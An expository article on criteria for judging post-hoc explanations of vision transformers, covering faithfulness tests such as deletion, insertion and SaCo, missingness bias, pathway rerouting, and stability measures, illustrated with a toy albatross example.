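# Criteria for post-hoc explanations of vision transformers: faithfulness, stability, sparsity and multi-level structure

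## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and what an explanation of it contains

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a list of numbers, and combining those lists until one of them is enough to predict the class. Its answers are often right, but a person can't tell from its millions of weights why it classified a photograph as an albatross and not a gull. A post-hoc explanation is meant to give the reason afterwards, without changing the trained model. Many methods produce such explanations, but their outputs differ so much in form that it is hard to say which is better. In *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) proposed five criteria for judging them and a method, PACE, built to meet all five.

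### From pixels to a class

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images by using image patches in place of words. Wang and colleagues explain ViT-Base in their experiments, the smallest of the three versions, with 86 million parameters. The model cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives (224 × 224) / (16 × 16) = 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. A photograph of 384 by 384 pixels gives 576 patches.

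Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns them into a vector called the patch embedding, which also has 768 numbers, though the lengths match only by coincidence at this model size. The model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. It then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every image. Together with the 196 patch vectors, it brings the first layer's input to 197 vectors, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues give 197 as the number of patches per image.

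Twelve layers follow, and each begins with attention. From every vector i the model computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all shorter vectors, and then forms

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √64),  oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the output oᵢ is a weighted average of the values at all 197 positions. In every layer, ViT-Base runs twelve of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each on vectors of length 64. It combines their outputs into 768 numbers and adds these to the vector already at position i. The layer ends with a small network that processes each vector separately, so information moves between patches only through attention.

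After the last layer, a linear map converts the 768 numbers of the class token into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. This step does not use the final patch embeddings, so information from the patches can affect the scores only by reaching the class token through attention in the preceding layers.

### What a late patch embedding describes

The vector at position 57 describes square 57 at the input, but it may not after one round of attention, which mixes in information from other patches. If a patch of sea has weight 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on a wing patch, its output already contains some information about the wing. The two patches can be any distance apart, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that spread their weight over most of the image. Many explanation methods nevertheless take the patch embeddings from the final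 layer and draw their results back onto the grid, as if each vector still described its original square.

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a trained model mixes information between patches, using ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The study applied the linear map trained to read the class token, unchanged, to single patch embeddings from the last layer. This classified the image correctly 75.75% of the time on average and 80.16% at the best position, against 84.20% for the class token itself. Even the embedding of a corner patch therefore usually contains enough information to identify the object. The paper's visualisations indicate that this mixing happens very late in the network. A feature in layer 5 was active on the gravel in a photograph and inactive on the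 lizard sitting there, while a last-layer feature for shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image.

Other measurements give different results. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on single patch embeddings do poorly in the higher layers of a standard vision transformer, probably because those embeddings stay local. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) describes patch embeddings gradually becoming more similar to the class token as depth increases. These studies used different models and tests, so their results may conflict less than they appear to. Ghiasi and colleagues' test also can't measure how much local information has been lost, because being able to read the class at every position shows only that global information has arrived there.

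Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, measured the two separately in a much larger model called DINOv2. About 2% of its patch embeddings, mostly in uniform background, were roughly ten times as long as the rest. A linear model recovered a patch's exact grid position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary embedding, but only 22.8% of the time from one of these outliers. When the task was to name an aircraft type from one embedding, accuracy was 79.1% for outliers and 17.1% for ordinary patches. They conclude that the model reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. They saw the outliers only in large versions of DINOv2. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in several smaller models, though not in the base-size DINOv2.

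A patch embedding from a late layer is therefore best read as a description of the patch in the context of its image. How much of the embedding reflects that context varies by model and even by patch. If a method labels such an embedding "wing", the label describes the vector, and the pixels at that spot may not show a wing.

The class token's attention output is a weighted average, and there is a similar doubt about whether the weights on the patches show where the answer came from. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this in versions of DINOv2 that have registers, which are extra blank tokens that give the model storage space outside the patches. They cut the class token's last-layer attention to the registers and compared the output with the original. The patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly in the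 two smaller models, the larger of which matches ViT-Base in size, but not in the two larger models.

### Explaining a finished model, or building one that explains itself

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to make a model's workings understandable. One is to restrict the model's form before training so that anyone can read off what it has learned, though this may reduce its accuracy. The other, the post-hoc approach, is to train whichever model predicts best and analyse it afterwards. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the analysis may misdescribe the model.

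Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, took the built-in route. In its simplest form their network computes f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in the input and θᵢ(x) is the weight that concept has for this input. Training penalises weights that do not behave like stable local coefficients. The explanation is the list of pairs (hᵢ, θᵢ), and since the network computes its prediction from exactly these numbers, the list cannot leave anything out. (Wang and colleagues use the letter θ differently, for the strengths of the concepts, and the rest of the discussion follows them.)

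*SAP-ViT* (2026), a vision transformer for classifying medical images, builds the explanation into the model. It computes the prediction from the last-layer patch embeddings instead of the class token, so the patches' contributions add up to the score. It still needs another module to trace those contributions back to the input, because each embedding may contain information from other patches.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that a post-hoc explanation may be the only option for an already trained model. Wang and colleagues favor post-hoc explanations for the practical reason that built-in methods require changes to the model that are hard to carry over to each new architecture.

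### Three forms of output, on one small image

A toy example makes the forms of post-hoc output easy to compare. Suppose a photograph of an albatross has only four patches: two show wing, one shows feather and one shows sea. There are four concepts, wing, feather, sea and grass, and the strength of a concept is the share of patches that show it. In that order the concept vector is

θ = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0).

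Suppose also that the model's score for "albatross" is 4 · wing + 2 · feather. For this image, the score is 4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5, and sea and grass have no effect on it. The concepts are close to those that Wang and colleagues obtained for the black-footed albatross in a dataset of 200 bird species and labeled ocean background, brown feather and long wing.

| Output | What it consists of | For the toy albatross |
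|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A score for every patch or pixel | wing 1.0, wing 1.0, feather 0.5, sea 0 |
| Selected regions | A small set of regions that is enough to support the prediction | the two wing patches |
| Concept vector | A strength for every concept | θ = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0) |

The heat map scores follow from the formula. Each patch supplies a quarter of the total strength, so a wing patch adds 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 to the score. Real models have no such formula, so methods have to estimate the scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of these methods, in four families. Gradient methods compute how the class score responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Class activation maps weight the model's internal feature maps by their influence on the class. Attention methods follow the attention weights through the layers, and perturbation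 methods cover parts of the image and record how the score changes.

Region selection returns a set of patches instead of a ranking. If a blanked-out patch adds nothing to the score, the two wing patches alone keep 2.0 of the 2.5 points, or 80%. Keeping the full score also requires the feather patch, so the selection depends on a threshold that a person sets.

A heat map shows where the evidence lies, but not whether a bright patch counted for its colour, shape or texture. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe this as having the "where" without the "what", which concept methods aim to supply. A concept vector lists what the image contains in the model's representation, but not how much each concept counts towards the prediction (here 4, 2, 0 and 0). In the toy image, sea has a strength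 of 0.25 although the score does not depend on it at all. Fel and colleagues treat estimating importance as a second step with its own methods.

### Where the concepts come from

In the toy example the four concepts were simply given. In practice a method has to find them in the model's activations, the vectors that the network produces at some layer. Fel and colleagues showed that the main techniques all solve versions of one problem. Collect the activations of many images or patches as the rows of a matrix A, with 768 columns for ViT-Base, and look for two smaller matrices such that

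A ≈ U Vᵀ, or in words: activations ≈ strengths × dictionary.

Each column of V is one concept, represented by a direction or a centre in the 768-dimensional space. The columns form the concept dictionary. Each row of U gives the strength of each concept in one activation. For the albatross, the rows of U are (1, 0, 0, 0) twice, then (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and their average is θ.

What separates the techniques is the restriction they place on U and V:

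- Clustering with the K-means algorithm assigns every activation to its nearest centre, as in the toy example. A patch that is half wing and half sea has to go to one or the other.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation allows mixtures but no negative numbers in either matrix. Concepts can then only add to one another, which tends to produce parts of objects.
- A sparse autoencoder trains a network to compute the strengths. In the version that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) sets out, an activation x gives strengths z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes zD, with D as the dictionary, close to x and penalises z so that few of its entries stay active.

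All of these techniques use a linear step to turn concept strengths back into activations, so a person can read an activation as a weighted sum of concepts. The step from activations to strengths can be non-linear. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) states a belief that this non-linearity may be essential for finding good concepts.

A person names each concept, for example "wing", after looking at the patches with the highest strength for it, because none of the techniques produces names. Someone also has to choose the number of concepts, which Wang and colleagues set to 100 for all their datasets.

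### What a good explanation should do

The five criteria of Wang and colleagues, in plain words:

- Faithfulness: the explanation matches what the model used, closely enough to recover its prediction.
- Stability: slightly altered copies of an image receive nearly the same explanation.
- Sparsity: only a few of the concepts play a part in the explanation of any one image.
- Multi-level structure: there are explanations for single patches, for whole images and for the dataset.
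- Parsimony: the total number of concepts is small.

Some of these criteria are older. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked for faithfulness, stability and explicitness (people can understand the explanation at once). For concepts, they also wanted fidelity (the concepts preserve the relevant information about the input), diversity (a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent the input) and grounding (each concept has an immediate meaning for a person). Murdoch and colleagues named predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures what the model has learned, is close to faithfulness. They left out stability because they regarded it as a precondition, and thought nobody should interpret a result that changes when the data or the model changes slightly.

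The 2024 list omits predictive accuracy because a post-hoc method leaves the model's predictions unchanged. It also omits the human audience, which is a bigger change. For Murdoch and colleagues, relevancy means insight for a particular audience into a particular problem, and they point out that a doctor with one patient needs something different from an engineer checking a classifier for racial bias. Wang and colleagues mention the reader's mental effort as a reason to use few concepts, but they also object to earlier evaluations that relied on subjective human ratings, and none of their five criteria requires asking a person whether the explanation helped.

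## Faithfulness: does the explanation match what the model used?

The faithfulness criterion in the 2024 list combines two demands, matching the model and recovering its prediction, and an explanation can meet one and fail the other. Researchers use the word for at least three properties, each with its own test:

- Recovery: the explanation alone is enough to work out what the model predicted. The test trains a simple classifier on the explanations and counts how often it reproduces the model's label.
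- Intervention: removing what the explanation marks as important changes the model's output, and removing the rest changes it little. Deletion and insertion tests measure this.
- Conservation: the scores in the explanation add up to the class score. The test is a sum.

Faithfulness does not depend on whether the explanation looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They argue that measuring faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people don't know how the model reached its answer. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

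Faithfulness is also distinct from localisation, which measures whether a heat map falls on the object. If a classifier recognises albatrosses by the sea behind them, a faithful heat map highlights the sea, not the bird. *DAVE* (2026), which presents a heat map method for vision transformers, therefore evaluates the two separately, using ImageNet's bounding boxes for localisation and pixel deletion for faithfulness. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) object on the same grounds to datasets with "ground-truth" explanations, because people annotated them from their own understanding of the image, which may not match how the model decides.

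### Reading the prediction back from the concepts

Wang and colleagues measure recovery with a logistic regression, a classifier that turns weighted sums of its inputs into class probabilities. The classifier predicts the vision transformer's label from the concept vector θ, and its accuracy is the faithfulness score.

The toy albatross shows that this can miss cases where a concept predicts the model's answer perfectly but has no part in producing it. Suppose the model labels 50 of 100 photographs "albatross", and those 50 are exactly the ones with sea in them. The rule "albatross if the strength of sea is above zero" then reproduces all 100 labels, and a regression fitted to the concept vectors gives sea a high weight. But the model's score depends only on wing and feather, so blanking out the sea patch lowers the strength of sea from 0.25 to 0 and leaves the score at 2.5.

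An explainer could pass more easily by giving each class its own fixed vector, whatever the image showed. In the formal set-up of Wang and colleagues, an explainer may take the predicted label as an input, along with the patch embeddings, so this method could reach 100% recovery.

Research on language models went through a similar debate about probing classifiers. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from another network's activations. It can reach high accuracy because the network represents the property or, if the probe is flexible enough, because the probe learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control task in which every word gets an arbitrary label, so the same kind of probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy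 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, indicates how much of the result comes from the network's activations. Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information its activations contain.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model leaves a trained network frozen and adds two parts: a projection from the network's activations to scores for named concepts, and a new classifier that predicts the class from those scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned projection with meaningless random directions as a control. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose towards that of the original network as they added random directions. Learned concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random directions.

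The reason is simple in the linear case. Suppose the activations vary in only m independent directions, so that each one is a = Uz for some list z of m numbers. Random concept scores are then c = Pa = PUz. If there are at least m of them, the matrix PU almost certainly has a left inverse (PU)⁺, and

z = (PU)⁺ c.

The scores therefore contain the entire activation, and a classifier trained on them can undo the scrambling and make the same predictions as the original network. Under weaker assumptions the recovery is only approximate, but it can still require far fewer random concepts than the activation vector has dimensions.

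Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested whether the concepts matched their names, using synthetic images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They trained the concept projection on pictures that showed the same concepts in a very different style. It identified concepts correctly 98% of the time in that style and 77% of the time on the target images. The new classifier still reached 100% accuracy because it learned to compensate for the wrong concepts. When they replaced it with the correct fixed rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. With concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, accuracy fell from 100% to 4%, when guessing would give about 3%. The damage came from errors that were correlated with particular activations. Random errors did much less harm because they tend to cancel out, and after training on true labels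 with 25% random noise, the fixed rule still reached 98%.

In that paper, "faithful" means that the score for "striped" goes up when an image shows stripes. This is a fourth property, correct naming, which a concept can have without influencing the network. The result still applies to recovery, because a logistic regression from θ to the label is a trained classifier of the same kind. Random concepts probably score well on vision transformers, since Ghiasi and colleagues could read the class from almost any patch embedding. A recovery score therefore means little without comparison to the score of an equal number of random directions.

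### Removing patches, removing concepts and adding up scores

Intervention tests change the input and run the model again. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, give the insertion test in a general form. Take an image x with d features (pixels or patches), rank them by their scores, and let xᵢ be a copy that keeps only the top i and replaces the others with a filler. If δ measures how well the model's output on the copy preserves its original output, for example through the probability of the predicted class, then

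insertion score = (1/d) Σᵢ δ(x, xᵢ).

A high value is good because it means a few top-ranked features restore the prediction early. Deletion, in its common form, removes the top-ranked features first, so a low average is good.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests explanations of vision transformers by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once from the most important down and once from the least important up. Faithfulness is the difference between the averages from the two runs. On ImageNet, the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored highest at 0.548 − 0.165 = 0.382, while attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, scored 0.269. Another method, AGCAM, did slightly better than BiCAM when the most important patches were removed first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better), so which method ranks first can depend on the order of removal.

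A conservation test adds up the scores of all patches and compares the sum with the class score, or with the difference between the class score and the score of a blank image. The toy albatross example shows that conservation and deletion measure different things. The first row of the table lists the true contributions in this example.

| Heat map (wing, wing, feather, sea) | Sum of scores (class score: 2.5) | Average class score during deletion, as a share of 2.5 |
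|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| 10, 10, 5, 0 | 25 | 0.20 |

The map in the middle row conserves the score exactly but gives most of the credit to the sea. The values in the bottom map are ten times too large, but they rank the patches correctly, and deletion depends only on the ranking. Conservation gives the values useful units, so a reader can say that a patch supplied 1.0 of 2.5 points, but it can't show that the points went to the right patches.

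Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the highest insertion score gives the best set of features at every size only if those sets are nested, so that the best pair contains the best single feature, for example. The best sets are always nested in a model that adds up feature contributions. In a real model, the best single patch might be the beak while the best pair is the two wing tips, in which case no ranking can give the best set at every size.

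In principle, the same kind of test works on concepts. One subtracts a concept's direction from the activations at some layer, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in the class score. But the last step of a vision transformer computes the class scores from the class token alone, so setting the "sea" concept to zero in all the final patch embeddings, or even setting the embeddings themselves to zero, leaves the scores unchanged. Concepts taken from these embeddings can thus do well on recovery even though changing them there can't affect the prediction. To find out whether the model uses them, one has to remove the patches from the image or edit an earlier layer, where attention can still carry the change to the class token.

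### Do the tests distinguish real explanations from random ones?

A random heat map contains no information about the model, so a faithfulness test should give it a clearly low score. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found that the usual deletion tests often fail to do this. They applied four of these tests to ten explanation methods on three vision transformers and three datasets. Random heat maps scored about as well as the real methods and better than some strong ones, including Transformer Attribution, which passes the class score back through the layers and combines it with gradients.

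One photograph of a linnet shows how this can happen. Wu and colleagues removed its pixels in steps of 10%, in the order given by each of three heat maps, one of them random. With all three, the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 by the time 30% of the pixels were gone, and it stayed low. The model can't recognize a picture with that many pixels missing, whichever ones they are. Deletion is also cumulative, so the effect of low-ranked pixels can be seen only after all the higher-ranked ones are gone.

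Their alternative, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), removes one group of pixels at a time:

1. Sort the pixels by heat map score and cut the ranking into K groups of equal size, G₁ to G_K. The main experiments use K = 10.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get its salience s(Gᵢ).
3. Replace the pixels of one group with the image's mean value, leave the rest intact, and record the drop dᵢ in the probability of the predicted class. Repeat for every group.
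4. Take every pair of groups in which Gᵢ ranks above Gⱼ. If dᵢ ≥ dⱼ, as the map implies, count s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ) as a reward. Otherwise count the same amount as a penalty.
5. Divide rewards minus penalties by rewards plus penalties. The result F lies between −1 and 1.

With one patch per group and the class score in place of the probability, the correct map of the toy albatross gets F = 1. The map that favours the sea puts five of the six pairs in the wrong order. Its penalties total 4.0 and its only reward is 0.1, so F = −3.9 / 4.1 ≈ −0.95. A random map orders each pair correctly about half the time, so its expected coefficient is zero.

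On real models random maps did score close to zero on all three datasets, and most of the real methods scored above zero. These are some of the ImageNet results of Wu and colleagues, averaged over the three models:

| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM (attention and gradients, all layers) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT (attention and gradients per patch) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
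| Raw attention, last layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Conservative LRP, which passes the class score back to the input under rules meant to preserve the total, is barely distinguishable from random scores. This fits the toy example, where a map could add up correctly and still credit the wrong patch. Adding gradients to last-layer attention raised the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.38 at K = 10. The ranking in the table also depends on K, the number of groups. ATTCAT is far behind Transformer Attribution with five groups but ahead of it with twenty, and the definition doesn't specify which K is correct.

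The coefficient's formula shows two further weaknesses. Wu and colleagues want a larger gap in salience to mean a larger gap in effect, but the coefficient uses the salience gap only to weight each pair of groups. Any map that puts the groups in the right order gets F = 1, even if its top group's salience is a hundred times too high. The second weakness comes from removing one group at a time. If one visible wing were enough for the full albatross score, removing either wing alone would change nothing, and both would look unimportant. Only a test that removed both together could show that the model depends on them.

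Noise also affects other ways of comparing methods. Nishankar and colleagues found that a measure called faithfulness correlation could not rank heat map methods (p = 0.57). A simple precaution is to report how much better a map scores than a random one on the same image. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of removing weights from a vision transformer, does this for 2,000 images. Heat maps of the full model had an insertion score 0.20 higher than random maps, and 0.32 higher after extra training. So a standard insertion test can separate a method from random scores, at least on average and with that set-up. However, a more confident model can get a higher insertion score without having a better heat map. In the same paper, training the pruned models to imitate another model's outputs increased the gain over random maps, but the insertion score fell once the study divided it by the model's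 confidence in the original image.

### The objection that masked images are unlike training images

The model was not trained on photographs with a third of their patches blacked out, so its prediction for one may reflect the black squares more than the loss of evidence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on ImageNet. When patches were blacked out at random, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. In a deletion test on this network, explanations generated for it did no better than random explanations or those generated for a different model.

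Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they take in an image as a set of vectors and don't need a complete grid. Jain and colleagues left out the vectors of the patches they wanted to remove. A small vision transformer then mostly kept its original prediction, or moved to a related class, even with large parts of the image gone. In the deletion test, its own explanations scored best, and random ones caused few changes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of the same contrast, in which vision transformers still classify images correctly without patches that made ResNet-50 fail when masked.

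The benefit comes from leaving the patches out, and a vision transformer can still misclassify an image when patches are blacked out instead. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a fine-tuned vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. This matters for the vision transformer results above because *What Helps—and What Hurts* sets patches to zero and Wu and colleagues fill them with the image's mean value, instead of leaving them out.

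For models or fillers where leaving patches out isn't an option, researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Realistic filling: a second model paints in plausible content, or one averages the output over several possible fillings. The painted content can bring errors of its own.
- Retraining: a method called ROAR removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from the training images, trains a new model on them and measures its accuracy. This needs a new model for every explanation method. It also leaks information, because the shape of the removed area can give away the class: an albatross-shaped hole is still good evidence of an albatross.
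- Fine-tuning on random holes: Zheng and colleagues train the model further on images with randomly chosen parts missing. They then remove a random sample of the parts that an explanation ranks highest, and never more than the model saw missing in training. One fine-tuned model serves for all explanation methods.
- Correcting the output: Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and fit a linear correction Wz + b to its class scores z, so that the corrected prediction on a masked image agrees with the prediction on the whole one. In medical tests this was often as good as retraining or better.

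Zheng and colleagues also checked whether their test ranks explanations correctly. They added increasing amounts of noise to the output of a good explanation method, so they knew the correct order of the versions in advance. Their test recovered this order better than earlier tests did. Plain removal sometimes ranked completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

Fine-tuning and output correction both replace the model under examination with a different one. Results for the fine-tuned copy apply to the original only if both models use the same evidence. Leaving patches out keeps the original weights, which makes it the cleanest choice for vision transformers, though the positions of the remaining patches still reveal the shape of the removed region.

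### High scores by a different internal route

Even a test that controls for strange inputs checks only the model's output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) asked whether a set of pixels can restore the model's prediction through a different computation from the one the model used on the whole image. They call this pathway rerouting.

To look for it, they built heat maps optimised only for a high insertion score. For each image, an optimiser adjusts five nested masks that replace 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the image with a plain colour. The masks are soft, so each pixel can be partly replaced. Gradient steps raise the model's score for its original prediction, while a penalty keeps each mask near its prescribed area. The heat map is the average of the five masks. On DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, these maps reached an insertion score of 0.844, compared with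 0.596 for the best of five existing methods.

The maps themselves are scattered specks, and they do much less well on deletion, with 0.184 against 0.061 for the best existing method. To see what happens inside the network, Zhang and McMillan first find the part of it that supports the prediction on the untouched image. In convolutional networks they look at a late layer and switch off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss hurts the predicted class most, until its probability has fallen to half. They keep those channels switched off and repeat the insertion test. The internal-path measure is

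ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with the channels on.

A low ρ means that the heat map's score depends on the channels behind the original prediction. If ρ is near 1, the score stays almost the same without those channels, so some other part of the network must be producing it. On the convolutional network VGG16, ρ was 0.79 for the optimised maps and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the existing methods in the main comparison. Switching off an equal number of random channels left ρ at about 0.99 or higher for every method, so losing channels does not by itself explain the drop.

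On DeiT-Small, they switch off patch vectors instead of channels, and the measure works poorly. The optimised maps had a ρ of 0.453, slightly below two established methods, AttnLRP (0.467) and SLOC (0.462). Judged by ρ alone, the optimised maps would look about as good as the maps from those methods.

The clearer evidence for the vision transformer comes from a test on an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan ran the optimiser on this image, targeting in turn each of the 999 ImageNet classes that DeiT-Small did not already predict for it. In 99.5% of cases, the model then predicted the target class. The image contained nothing for a mask to reveal, but a soft mask blends the image with a second plain colour. This blending can create a pattern, which is enough to produce the prediction.

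They then added a constraint that discards any part of a gradient step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. This reduced the success rate on the black image from 99.5% to 0.1%. The insertion score on ordinary images fell from 0.844 to 0.609, which is still slightly above the best existing method. The activations in the last attention layer also stayed closer to their original values, but that is weaker evidence, since the constraint acts on those same activations.

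The black-image result comes from masks that an optimiser tuned to the test, so it doesn't show that ordinary heat maps reroute the computation. It matters most for methods that train on the insertion score, such as Møller and colleagues' Ra-NEM, which trains a network to produce rankings with a high insertion score for any image. They report that Ra-NEM also does well on the stability of its maps and on the size of the smallest set of features whose removal changes the prediction, and that its maps respond as they should when one randomises the model's weights. None of these checks compares the internal computation with the one on the original image. Ra-NEM may be less able to exploit the test than Zhang and McMillan's optimiser, because its one network has to serve all images, whereas the optimiser fits a mask to each. Applying ρ or the black-image test to Ra-NEM would help to settle this.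 Zhang and McMillan add that they demonstrated rerouting only with black, blurred and single-colour fillings, and that more realistic ones may limit it.

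## Stability: does the explanation stay the same when it should?

Suppose that someone brightens the albatross photograph slightly and the model still classifies it in the same way, but the concept vector comes out quite different. A reader then has little reason to trust either vector. The stability criterion of Wang and colleagues covers this case. Researchers use the word for three kinds of agreement, and this case belongs to the first:

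- Input stability: the explanation changes little when the image changes slightly.
- Rerun stability: an explainer that uses random numbers gives nearly the same result when it runs twice on the same image.
- Dictionary stability: a method that learns its concepts again, from the same data but with new random numbers, finds the same concepts.

An explainer can have one kind of stability without the others. A trained sparse autoencoder computes concept strengths with a fixed formula, so running it twice on the same image gives identical results, but training it again may produce a very different dictionary of concepts.

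### Measuring the change

For a concept vector θ and the vector θ′ of the altered image, a simple measure is the relative change

‖θ − θ′‖ / ‖θ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The toy albatross has θ = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0). If the brighter copy gives θ′ = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0), the difference is (0.10, −0.05, −0.05, 0), with length √0.015 ≈ 0.122. The length of θ is √0.375 ≈ 0.612, so the relative change is 0.20. A value of zero means that the explanation did not change at all.

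This describes a single altered copy, and another copy might do worse. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore defined Max-Sensitivity as the largest change within a given distance r of the image:

max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖.

Here Φ(f, x) is the explanation of model f for image x. It is impossible to check every image within the radius, so in practice one samples some at random and takes the largest change found, which may miss the worst case. The value also depends on the scale of the explanation's scores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that this makes it hard to compare methods whose scores have different ranges. Multiplying every score in a heat map by ten makes its Max-Sensitivity ten times higher, even though the picture looks the same. Dividing by the length of the original explanation,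 as in the relative change above, removes this problem.

An older measure by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and takes the maximum over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The division matters when an explanation changes abruptly. If an explanation shifts by 0.1 as soon as any pixel changes, its Max-Sensitivity can be 0.1 at every radius, but the ratio grows without limit as the change in the input shrinks.

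Randomness in the explainer complicates all of these measurements. LIME and SHAP perturb an input many times and fit a simple model to the results, so two runs on the same photograph can differ if they sample different perturbations. If two runs on the unaltered albatross already differ by 0.15, much of the 0.20 above may be sampling noise. One can use the same random numbers for both images, or report the difference between reruns next to the difference between images. Averaging n independent runs shrinks the random error by a factor of √n, so a hundred runs reduce it to a tenth, but averaging doesn't reduce errors that every run shares.

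### Explanations that never change, and explanations that should

An explainer that returns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for every image scores zero, the best possible value, on every measure so far, and its reruns always agree. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity but gives the reader no information.

A recovery test would detect this explainer, because no classifier can predict different labels from identical vectors. It would not detect an explainer that gives each class its own fixed vector, which is also perfectly stable as long as the predicted class stays the same. Changing the image does detect it. For example, blanking out the sea patch in the albatross image should reduce the strength of sea to zero, but it stays at 0.25 in the fixed vector.

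In the opposite case, the explanation should change. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites one definition that requires stability only under minor variations in unimportant features. Suppose a small shadow falls across the albatross's wing, and the model still predicts "albatross" but now relies mostly on the feathers. A faithful explanation has to change too, even though few pixels differ and the label is the same.

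Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, give an example of this in a small network trained to separate two classes of points. They moved some points slightly, and the network still assigned them to the original class. Its internal activations for some of them, however, were now far from the original ones and resembled those of the other class. To allow for such cases, they compare the change in the explanation e with a change elsewhere:

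| Measure | The change in the explanation is divided by the change in |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | the input |
| Relative representation stability | the model's internal activations |
| Relative output stability | the class scores |

All three take the maximum over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite their names, a high value means an unstable explanation. The divisor has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero.

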